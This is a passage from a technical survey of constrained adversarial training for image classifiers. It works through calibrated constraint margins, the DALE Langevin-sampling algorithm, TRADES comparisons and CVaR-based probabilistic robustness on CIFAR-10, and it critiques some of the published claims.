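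The same paper explains why the violations are often small. The cosine problem goes wrong because two very different solutions minimise the Lagrangian equally well. Elenter and colleagues assume that the nominal loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu_0$, and that the constraint losses are convex in the outputs too. The losses can satisfy these assumptions even though they are non-convex in the weights. The Lagrangian then has a single minimiser over the idealised class of functions, and this minimiser is feasible at the best dual variables. Any function whose Lagrangian value is within $g$ of the minimum lies within $\sqrt{2g/\mu_0}$ of that minimiser. A rich network can get close to the minimum, so its outputs, and hence its constraint losses, are close to those of the feasible solution.

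For $m$ constraints, the bound on the difference in any constraint loss is

$$M\big[1+\kappa(1+\Lambda)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu}{\mu_0}\,(1+\Lambda)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ again stands for the size of the optimal dual variables, though the original uses slightly different dual variables in the two places, and $\kappa$ measures how well-conditioned the problem is. Because $\nu$ appears under a square root, the network must approximate the rich class four times as closely to halve the bound. The bound holds for every minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal dual variables, so no random draw is needed. A related result covers the best dual variables reached in training, with extra terms for the step size and for incomplete minimisation.

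Elenter and colleagues checked both predictions on COMPAS with a two-layer network. The model from the last iteration had accuracy and constraint violations similar to those of the randomised one. When they made the model class richer, the violations fell by up to a factor of ten.

They did not test attacked images, and their assumptions would need to be adapted for that case. The exact worst-case loss over a set of perturbations is still convex in the function's outputs, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, but it isn't smooth, and the theorem requires smoothness. Two functions can also agree closely on ordinary images and differ on perturbed ones, so a small $\nu$ on ordinary images would not be enough. The analysis also leaves out sampling error. So for CIFAR-10, the evidence that the final network is good enough comes from testing it.

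### Constraint levels that hold with a chosen probability

Even if training finds the best model on the sample, and that model satisfies the sampled constraint, it may still violate the true constraint. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, show that under standard conditions, and for a single constraint that affects the solution, this happens half the time in large samples. Training lowers the loss on the constraint sample only to $c$, because going lower would raise the nominal loss. The true expected loss then equals $c$ plus a sampling error that is as likely to be positive as negative, so more data reduces the size of the violations but not their frequency.

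This is compatible with PACC learning, which allows an excess of $\gamma$. It matters when the limit is a hard one. A developer can leave a margin for sampling error, but a margin large enough for every model in the class at once is usually far too cautious. Xue and colleagues start from a margin that depends on the model:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell_j(\theta)+z_\alpha\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}\ \le\ c$$

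Here $\ell_j(\theta)$ is the loss on example $j$ of the constraint sample, $\hat\sigma(\theta)$ is the standard deviation of those losses, and $z_\alpha$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for a 95% chance of meeting the constraint). With a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.016, so a limit of 0.4 would be tightened to 0.384 during training. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 0.052. How much the margin increases the nominal loss depends on the dual variable.

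The margin is hard to optimise because adding a standard deviation can make a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues therefore reweight the sample instead. They let the weights on the $n$ examples differ slightly, by an amount that shrinks as $n$ grows, and require the weighted average loss to stay below $c$ for the worst allowed weights. In large samples this has nearly the same effect as the margin, but it preserves convexity, doesn't require a separate estimate of the standard deviation, and can be solved with dual updates.

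They tested the method on a simulated stock-ordering problem, repeated 1,000 times, and on census data with a fairness constraint, repeated 100 times. In the census experiment, the plain constraint held about half the time, as predicted, and the calibrated versions held about as often as intended. Replacing the plain constraint with one calibrated to hold with 95% probability raised the classification error by about two percentage points. A target probability is harder to reach when several constraints must hold together. If independent constraints each hold with probability 95%, two both hold about 90% of the time, and ten all hold about 60% of the time. When the constraints are correlated, the developer has to estimate the correlations to set the joint probability.

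The theory behind these probabilities does not fit large networks well. It assumes that the best setting of the parameters is unique and that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction around it, but many different settings of a large network's weights produce the same outputs. It also assumes that the constraint is active, with a positive dual variable. In the CIFAR-10 run, the dual variable ended between 0 and 0.5. If it was zero, the constraint had slack and the one-half rule would not apply.

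The calibration has another limit for attacked images. Xue and colleagues assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, so their margin covers only sampling error, not the underestimate of the loss that comes from training against a weak attack.

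## Sampling worst-case perturbations: dual adversarial learning with Langevin dynamics

PGD returns one perturbation per image, which isn't guaranteed to be the worst in the allowed set. Robey and colleagues replaced the search for a single worst perturbation with an average over a distribution of damaging ones. Their training algorithm, Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE), approximately samples perturbations from this distribution using Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that climbs a function in small, noisy steps.

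### Robustness as the goal, clean accuracy as the limit

DALE reverses the roles of the two losses. Chamon and Ribeiro capped the loss on attacked images, whereas Robey and colleagues minimise it and cap the loss on ordinary ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\rho$$

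The level $\rho$ states how much loss on clean images the developer will accept in exchange for robustness.

A simple example shows why accuracy on clean images can trade off against accuracy under attack. Suppose one feature of an image agrees with the correct label 90% of the time, and no allowed perturbation can change it. A second feature agrees 98% of the time, but an attacker can always flip it. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right on 90% of images with or without an attack, while one that uses only the second is right on 98% of clean images and none under attack. To reach 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to rely on the second feature for 62.5% of images, which lowers its accuracy under attack to 34%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues analysed a more careful version of this example in 2018. Real networks may face a milder trade-off, since a better network or more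 data can improve both accuracies.

Robey (2024) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, that the theory also applies with the objective and the constraint exchanged, so that training minimizes the adversarial loss subject to a limit on the loss on ordinary images. Ordinary images don't change as the model trains, so the developer can estimate the constraint from a fixed sample without running any attack. A weak attack then makes the network less robust than it could have been, but it can't make an infeasible network look feasible. However, the developer gets no guarantee of any particular level of robustness.

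### Turning a maximum into an average

Take one image and one model, and write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss at perturbation $\delta$. The derivation has four steps.

1. The maximum of $\ell$ is the lowest ceiling that the loss never exceeds. So instead of maximising over $\delta$, we can minimise a number $t$ subject to $\ell(\delta)\le t$ for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$. This is the epigraph form. It has one unknown and infinitely many constraints, and such problems are called semi-infinite.
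2. Each constraint gets its own dual variable $\lambda(\delta)\ge 0$. The Lagrangian is
$$t+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,[\ell(\delta)-t]\,d\delta\;=\;t\Big(1-\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta\Big)+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta$$
3. Now minimise over $t$, which may be any number. Unless $\lambda$ integrates to exactly 1, some choice of $t$ sends the Lagrangian to minus infinity. Only functions $\lambda$ that integrate to 1 remain in play, and a non-negative function that integrates to 1 is a probability density.
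4. With that condition the first term is zero. What remains is to maximise $\int\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta$, the expected loss when $\delta$ is drawn from $\lambda$.

Every image has its own density, written $\lambda(\delta\,|\,x,y)$, and the training objective averages over images as before.

The new problem is linear in $\lambda$, so it has no local maxima to get stuck in, however irregular the network's loss is. But the unknown is now a function over the whole perturbation set, which has 3,072 dimensions for a small colour image, rather than a single perturbation. The difficult step is now sampling from the right density instead of finding the maximum loss.

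### The shape of the density

To find the best density explicitly, Robey and colleagues limit how concentrated it can be by requiring $\int\lambda^2\le c$. If $\Delta$ has volume 1 and the density is spread evenly over a fraction $v$ of $\Delta$, this integral equals $1/v$, so a larger $c$ permits a narrower density.

Let $\gamma$ be the multiplier for this cap and $\mu$ the multiplier for the requirement that $\lambda$ integrate to 1. At each $\delta$, the best density maximises $\lambda\ell-\gamma\lambda^2-\mu\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\ell-\mu)/2\gamma$, or zero where that is negative. After absorbing the factor of 2 into $\gamma$, we get

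$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \ell(\delta)-\mu\big)}{\gamma}$$

The constant $\mu$ is the loss threshold mentioned earlier, and perturbations whose loss is below it have zero probability. The constant $\gamma$ rescales the result to integrate to 1, so choosing $\mu$ fixes $\gamma$. Both constants differ from image to image.

For example, the toy model from the first section has loss $(\theta+\delta)^2$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $\theta=0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, with a loss of 2.25. Perturbations drawn uniformly from this range have an average loss of 0.58. The optimal densities give the following results.

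| Threshold $\mu$ | $\gamma$ | Perturbations drawn | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.167 | $-1$ to $1$ | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.914 to 1 | 2.17 |
| approaching 2.25 | approaching 0 | only $\delta=1$ | approaching 2.25 |

Robey and colleagues single out two special cases, shown in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, $\mu=0$ and the density is proportional to the loss. They call this density over-smoothed because it spreads probability over too many harmless perturbations. In the bottom row, $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, the threshold rises to the maximum loss, and all the probability concentrates on the worst perturbation.

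### Whether the average equals the maximum

Robey and colleagues state that the worst-case problem and the sampling problem have the same optimal value, and that the best density is spread out, with $\gamma$ above zero. They conclude that finding worst-case perturbations is not essential. The table shows that the two values can't be exactly equal when $\gamma$ is positive, because the expected loss is below 2.25 in every such row.

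The same holds in general. If $\gamma$ is positive, the threshold lies below the maximum loss. When a continuous loss varies over a connected set, such as all changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, some perturbations have losses between the threshold and the maximum. The density gives these perturbations some probability, so the average loss is below the maximum. The two are equal only if the loss is constant over the whole set.

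The error is in the appendix, where the proof assumes that an optimal density exists. It notes that this density's squared integral is finite and picks a cap $c$ large enough to include it. But a density can reach the maximum only if the loss is at its highest over a region with positive volume. If the loss peaks at a single point, no optimal density exists, and for any cap, a larger one gives a higher expected loss.

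The result can be repaired by reading "maximum over densities" as a least upper bound, which densities approach without reaching. The two problems then have the same value in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero. This supports the conclusion that perturbations drawn from a small region near the worst one are almost as good for training as the worst one, but it does not support sampling with a large $\gamma$.

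A large $\gamma$ can even favour the wrong model. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 at every perturbation, while model B has a loss of 2 on 1% of the perturbation set and 0.5 on the rest. A has the lower worst-case loss, but under the over-smoothed density B's expected loss is 0.56, compared with 1 for A. A developer who capped the worst-case loss at 0.8 and used this expected loss to check it would accept B, whose true worst-case loss is 2.

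### The algorithm line by line

The thesis presents DALE more clearly than the 2021 paper, whose pseudo-code omits a sign function that its update formula includes. The procedure starts with initial weights $\theta$ and a dual variable $\nu = 0$, then repeats the following steps.

1. Take a batch of $m$ images and set each perturbation $\delta_i$ to zero.
2. For each image, compute $U_i=\log\ell_{\text{pert}}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$, the logarithm of the loss that the attack tries to raise.
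3. Draw random noise $\xi_i$ from a Laplace distribution, one value per pixel, and update
$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta_i+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta U_i+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_i\big)\Big]$$
Here $\eta$ is the step size, the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Pi_\Delta$ projects the result back into the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the perturbation has taken $L$ steps.
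5. Update the network by one gradient step on $\ell_{\text{ro}}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)+\nu\,\ell_{\text{nom}}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$, averaged over the batch.
6. After all the batches, average the clean loss over the training data, subtract $\rho$, multiply by the dual step size and add the result to $\nu$. If $\nu$ becomes negative, set it to zero.

The algorithm allows three different losses. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used cross-entropy for the clean loss $\ell_{\text{nom}}$ and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence for the other two. The KL divergence measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move when the image is perturbed, so a useless network that gives every image the same prediction has a divergence of zero and counts as perfectly robust. A constraint of 0.8 on the clean loss rules this network out, because its cross-entropy with ten classes is at least 2.3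 on balanced data. With a KL loss, the attack also has to start from a small random displacement rather than from exactly $\delta=0$, as it does in step 1, because the divergence at $\delta=0$ is zero and has no logarithm.

The dual step size on CIFAR-10 was 0.001. With one update per epoch, as in step 6, $\nu$ would rise by only 0.0015 per epoch for a network that guesses evenly among the classes. Yet in the plotted run the constraint held after several epochs, and $\nu$ then began to fall. This would fit better with an update after every batch, or about 390 updates per epoch. Anyone reproducing the run may want to check the update frequency in the code.

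The size of $\nu$ reflects how hard it is to be robust while keeping the clean loss low. Robey and colleagues bound its optimal value, $\nu^\star$. Suppose some classifier has zero clean loss and a worst-case loss of $W$. Its Lagrangian at $\nu^\star$ is $W-\nu^\star\rho$. This is at least the lowest value of the Lagrangian at $\nu^\star$, which is at least zero, so $\nu^\star\le W/\rho$. If $W$ is 10, $\nu^\star$ is at most 20 when $\rho=0.5$ and at most 100 when $\rho=0.1$. The bound matters because the dual variable multiplies the sampling error in the guarantee on the duality gap. That guarantee assumes the exact maximum in the objective and does not cover sampler errors.

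### One iteration by hand

This example uses the toy model again, with $\theta=0.5$, a loss of $(\theta+\delta)^2$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. On clean data the loss is $\theta^2$. The level is $\rho=0.01$. The attack has step size $\eta=0.5$ and temperature $T=1$, so the noise is multiplied by 1.

At $\delta=0$ the loss is 0.25, and its logarithm has slope $2/(\theta+\delta)=4$. If the noise is $-1.3$, the slope and noise sum to 2.7, which is positive, so $\delta$ moves up by the full step to 0.5. Noise below $-4$ would move $\delta$ down, and a Laplace draw that low has a probability of 0.9%.

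At $\delta=0.5$ the loss is 1 and the slope has fallen to 2, so the chance of a reversal is now 6.8%. With a noise draw of 0.4, the perturbation moves to 1, which is the worst case. Another upward step would take it to 1.5, and the projection would return it to 1.

The next step updates the model using only the attacked loss, because $\nu$ is still zero. The slope of this loss in $\theta$ is $2(\theta+\delta)=3$, so a learning rate of 0.1 lowers $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.2. The clean loss is then 0.04, which exceeds the level by 0.03. With a dual step size of 1, $\nu$ rises to 0.03, so the following model update gives the clean loss a small weight.

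### What the noise adds to PGD

Without the noise, steps 2 to 4 are PGD, because the logarithm rescales the gradient without changing its sign, and the update uses only the sign. Robey and colleagues describe PGD as the limit of their sampler when the temperature goes to zero.

In principle, the noise lets a perturbation leave a low peak, such as $\delta=-1$ in the toy model, where the loss is 0.25 and PGD would stay. It should also make repeated runs on the same image give different perturbations, whose spread matches the target density. An ideal sampler would need many small steps and a Metropolis-Hastings correction to achieve that match. Robey and colleagues leave out the correction, as is common with Langevin methods.

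They chose the over-smoothed density as the target because sampling from it does not require $\mu$ and $\gamma$. The gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of $\log\ell$, since the unknown normalising constant drops out. With a positive threshold, much of the perturbation set would have zero probability, and a sampler that started there would have no gradient to follow. (The 2021 paper calls the truncated density discontinuous. It is continuous if the loss is continuous and $\gamma$ is positive, but the missing gradient is still an obstacle.) In the thesis, Robey leaves better approximations of the two constants to future work.

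Taken literally, the over-smoothed density would be a very weak attack on images. Suppose the loss is the average of the perturbations to $d$ pixel values, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Uniform random noise gives an average loss of 0.5. The over-smoothed density gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{6d}$, which is 0.67 for one pixel value but only 0.50005 for 3,072. Strongly damaging perturbations make up such a tiny share of the allowed set that doubling their probability makes almost no difference.

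In practice, DALE avoids this problem by using very little noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise multiplier $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ was 0.0001. In standard Langevin dynamics with Gaussian noise, a temperature of $T$ changes the sampled density from $\ell$ to $\ell^{1/T}$. With a step of 2/255, the size used for the PGD baseline, the exponent would be about 1.6 million, which puts nearly all the probability on the highest peaks. This formula does not apply exactly to DALE because of its sign function, but the noise has just as little direct effect. A pixel where the slope of the log loss is 0.001 has a 0.002% chance of moving the wrong way, and the chance reaches 18% only where the slope is as small as 0.0001.

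So the sampler in the experiments is close to PGD, and much closer to the second special case than to the density that motivated it. Robey and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.000001 to 0.1 and found that robustness got worse above 0.0001. They report no run without noise, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the noise helps.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, larger than those Chamon and colleagues used. The baselines include PGD adversarial training and TRADES, a widely used method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019.

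TRADES starts from the observation that a network can fail under attack in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the image correctly but have a decision boundary so close that a small perturbation crosses it. Each kind of failure gets its own term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

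The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalizes changes in the prediction near the image. The weight $\beta$ is fixed in advance, so TRADES is a penalty method. Robey and colleagues used the common value of 6.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
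| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| DALE, $\rho=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% | 421 |
| DALE, $\rho=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| DALE, $\rho=1.1$ | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

At $\rho=0.8$, DALE beats PGD training by 1.2 points on clean images and 2 points under attack. It beats TRADES by 4.3 points on clean images and 0.5 under attack. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so the 0.5-point difference could be due to chance. The tables also don't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

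Robey and colleagues emphasise that DALE at $\rho=0.8$ was the only method to reach both 85% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack. A second table in the appendix lists 83.8% clean accuracy for the same setting. The claim doesn't depend on this entry, because a network at $\rho=0.7$ in the same table reaches 85.3% clean accuracy and 50.3% under attack.

That appendix table shows how the level controls the trade-off. At $\rho=0.1$ the ResNet-18 reached 93.0% accuracy on clean images but only 1.5% under attack. At 0.3 it reached 88.7% and 31.2%, and at 0.5 it reached 86.0% and 48.4%. Loosening the level from 0.5 to 1.1 lowered clean accuracy by nearly four points and raised accuracy under attack by a little over three. Most of the gain in robustness therefore comes by $\rho=0.5$, and a developer who can accept a clean accuracy of 86% has little reason to loosen the level much further.

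A larger network, ResNet-50, did best under attack at $\rho=0.6$, with 86.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.0% under attack. At $\rho=1.1$ these fell to 80.4% and 49.9%. Raising $\rho$ loosens the constraint, which can't make the best achievable objective worse, since every model that was allowed before is still allowed. The decline must therefore come from imperfect training, overfitting, or the difference between the KL divergence that DALE minimises and the accuracy in the table.

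The levels themselves guarantee very little about accuracy. A network that gave the correct label a probability of 45% on every image would have an average cross-entropy of 0.8, but it could still get every image wrong if it always gave another label a higher probability. The networks did far better because they classified most images correctly, though with low confidence.

DALE needs few attack steps. At $\rho=1.0$, training with three steps gave 50.2% accuracy under attack, against 51.2% with ten and 51.4% with twenty. PGD training reached 41.5% with three steps and 48.1% with ten. This is a practical advantage because the attack accounts for most of the computation. But the two methods use different losses as well as different samplers, so the KL divergence may be responsible for the gain.

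### Does the dual update matter?

To test whether adapting the weight helps, Robey and colleagues ran DALE with $\nu$ fixed at ten values from 0.1 to 1.0.

| Fixed $\nu$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

None of the ten runs reached 50% under attack. They concluded that DALE's strong robustness relies on updating the dual variable during training.

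The results don't support this. The run with $\nu=0.1$ has the same clean accuracy as constrained training at $\rho=0.4$ and is 5.2 points more accurate under attack. It also beats constrained training at $\rho=0.5$ on both measures. Constrained training is more accurate under attack only at looser levels, where its clean accuracy is lower. Accuracy under attack was highest at $\nu=0.1$, the smallest weight tested, so those looser levels should be compared with even smaller weights, which put more emphasis on robustness, but the experiment didn't include any.

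The ablation also casts doubt on the comparison with TRADES. Dividing DALE's objective by a fixed $\nu$ gives the TRADES objective with $\beta=1/\nu$, so the TRADES baseline corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.17. Apart from a tiny amount of noise, DALE near that value should be nearly the same method as the baseline, but the DALE runs on either side of it have clean accuracies of 86.4% and 86.8%, while the baseline has 80.7%. One possible cause is that TRADES scales the whole loss up by a factor of six, which makes the steps larger and weakens the effect of weight decay, a separate penalty on the size of the weights. With a fixed weight, DALE already had most of its advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy.

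The main argument for the constraint is then convenience. As Ramirez and colleagues argue, a developer can set a limit on the clean loss and let training find the weight. The fixed-weight runs do not show the constraint achieving a better final trade-off than a tuned penalty could.

Robey has since softened his claim. In 2021, he and his co-authors wrote that DALE outperformed the best existing methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In his thesis, he writes that it performs similarly to them and outperforms them in some cases. MNIST had little room for improvement. Under a 10-step attack on that dataset, DALE reached 94.5% accuracy and TRADES reached 94.0%.

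### Stronger attacks

All these accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack. Current work mostly uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled in 2020. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one is a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard, ranks networks by this score, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

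Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with a different attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the original evaluations had often overstated robustness by more than 10 points. Some defences had made the network's gradients useless to PGD without making the network more robust.

Plain adversarial training holds up better. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network similar in design to the ResNet-18, trained with 10-step PGD, kept 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The PGD-trained network in the DALE comparison scored 48.1% under the weaker attack. The two training recipes differ, but these results suggest that the weaker attack overestimates robust accuracy by a few points rather than ten. DALE's lead under attack is also only 0.5 to 2 points at $\rho=0.8$, so the order of the methods could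 change under AutoAttack, for which Robey and colleagues reported no scores.

Robey warns in the thesis that heuristic attacks undermine confidence in robustness results when the attack used in training differs from the one used in testing. In a later chapter, he questions whether attackers should maximise the cross-entropy. Training lowers it because this also limits the error rate, but raising it doesn't necessarily cause an error. If an attacker raises it from 0.1 to 0.6 on one image, the correct label still has a probability of 55%. Robey therefore argues that attacker and defender should optimise different quantities. DALE has the same problem, since its density is higher for perturbations with a high loss whether or not they change the predicted label.

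### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

Results on CIFAR-10 have improved considerably since 2021. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 networks that *RobustBench* lists for perturbations of 8/255. Their accuracy averages 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, reaches 93.6% and 75.3%. Its accuracy under attack is more than 20 points higher than that of any DALE network, even though AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to test DALE. It also has higher clean accuracy than the DALE networks in the main comparison. Much of the progress came from larger networks and from millions of extra training images produced by generative models.

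The pace has slowed, since no network in this collection is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, one by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, but that network has the same WideResNet-94-16 design.

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found them 7.6 points less accurate, on average, than ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design. In the DALE experiments, clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training by 9 points for DALE at $\rho=0.8$, 10.2 for PGD training and 13.3 for TRADES. The MeanSparse network's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and AutoAttack still makes the network misclassify about a fifth of the images that it otherwise classifies correctly.

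## Between the average and the worst case: probabilistic and pointwise constraints

A model can meet a limit of 0.1 on average loss with a loss of 0.1 on every input, or with a loss of 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. If that tenth consists of every patient from one hospital, the model fails all of them and still satisfies the constraint.

A bound on the average loss limits how common high losses can be. If the loss is never negative and its average is at most $c$, Markov's inequality caps the share of inputs with a loss of $t$ or more at $c/t$. With $c = 0.1$, at most 10% of inputs can have a loss of 1 or more, and at most 5% can have a loss of 2 or more. However, the inequality does not identify which inputs these are.

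With several requirements, the model can meet every limit on average and still fail everywhere. Suppose each of two regions contains half of the inputs, and both requirements have a level of 0.1:

| | Loss in requirement 1 | Loss in requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0 | 0.2 |
| Region B | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both constraints hold on average, but neither region meets both requirements. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to average constraints and proposes limiting the loss on almost every input instead.

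Adversarial requirements take the worst perturbation of each image, then average over images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) loosens the worst-case step by letting the model fail on a small share of each image's perturbations.

### Robustness to most perturbations

In probabilistically robust learning, the developer chooses a tolerance $\rho$ and a distribution of perturbations, such as the uniform distribution over all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. An image counts as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbed copies. Training minimises the share of such images:

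$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\ne y\big)>\rho\,\big\}\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ returns a label, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For other losses, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$ replaces the maximum over perturbations. This quantile is called the value at risk in finance. At $\rho=0$, it equals the maximum loss, ignoring a set of perturbations with zero probability.

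At $\rho=1/2$ it is the median loss. Robey and colleagues state that the problem then reduces to minimising the average loss if the perturbation distribution is symmetric, but this also requires the losses to have equal mean and median. In the toy model from the first section, with $\theta=0$ and $\delta$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the loss $\delta^2$ has mean 1/3 and median 1/4.

The developer fixes the perturbation distribution before training, so the randomly perturbed images are a distribution shift rather than an adversarial perturbation. They are easy to sample, but which of them make up the worst fraction $\rho$ still depends on the model.

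### Conditional value at risk

The value at risk is hard to minimise, and it ignores the size of the losses above it. Robey and colleagues therefore train on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\rho$ of the losses. Suppose ten random perturbations of one image give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0.

| $\rho$ | Value at risk | CVaR |
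|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At $\rho=0.2$, the CVaR is the average of 0.8 and 2.0. If the largest loss rose from 2 to 10, the value at risk would stay at 0.5, but the CVaR would rise to 5.4. The CVaR is never below the value at risk, so an upper bound on the CVaR also bounds the value at risk. The CVaR equals the average loss at $\rho=1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $\rho$ approaches zero.

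Training does not need to sort the losses, because the CVaR is also the solution of a minimisation over one number $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(0,\ \ell(\delta)-\alpha)\big]\Big\}$$

For the ten losses and $\rho=0.2$, the expression in braces is 1.6 at $\alpha=0.3$, 1.4 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5 at $\alpha=1$. It is convex in $\alpha$ for any network, whereas the search for a worst perturbation can be non-convex.

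### Training on random perturbations

For each batch, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Count the losses at or above the image's current $\alpha$. If there are $k$, replace $\alpha$ by $\alpha-\eta_\alpha\,(1-k/(\rho M))$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until $\alpha$ has had $T$ updates.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's weights to lower the average of $\max(0,\ell-\alpha)/\rho$. Only perturbations with a loss above $\alpha$ contribute.

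Robey and colleagues used 20 perturbations and a step size of 1, and found little benefit from more than ten updates of $\alpha$. They claim that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but this depends on the settings. Ten updates with 20 perturbations each take 200 forward passes per image, compared with ten forward and ten backward passes for ten-step PGD.

These settings also work poorly for small tolerances. Twenty draws have only an 18% chance of including a perturbation from the worst 1%. At $\rho=0.01$, a single loss above $\alpha$ raises $\alpha$ by 4, and a round with no such loss lowers it by only 1. Most cross-entropy losses of a trained network are well below 1, so $\alpha$ would usually exceed every sampled loss, and the weights would then receive no gradient. This may be why Robey and colleagues suspected that training was unstable at small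 $\rho$.

Robey and colleagues chose $\rho$ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and were somewhat surprised that larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness. But $\rho$ is the fraction of worst losses to average over, so a value above 1 has no meaning. In the algorithm as written, a value above 1 makes $\alpha$ fall at every update once it is below all the losses. The network then trains on the average loss divided by $\rho$, which is ordinary training on randomly perturbed images with smaller gradients. They do not report which value of $\rho$ produced their main results, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the CVaR.

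### Accuracy against noise and against attacks

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 8/255, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images robust to 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary, on randomly perturbed images | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
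| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Probabilistically robust training lowered clean accuracy by about half a point and made far more images robust to 99% of random perturbations. Robey and colleagues report that it beat every other method by more than six points, but in the table the lead is a little under six points at a tolerance of 1% and 6.4 points at 5%.

The PGD column shows that this gives little protection against an attacker. The network withstood attacks on 0.7% of images, fewer than the ordinary network. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it reached 95.0% on clean images and 3.1% under attack. On MNIST it reached 26.0% under attack, compared with 94.5% for PGD training. Robey and colleagues also plot results for a range of tolerances. A smaller $\rho$ raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy. The networks in their main tables are at the noise-resistant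 end of that range.

A developer who expects sensor noise may be satisfied with 88.6%. A 1% tolerance is much looser than it sounds against an attacker, because the attacker needs only one bad perturbation and will look for it.

### Why tolerating a few failures is cheap

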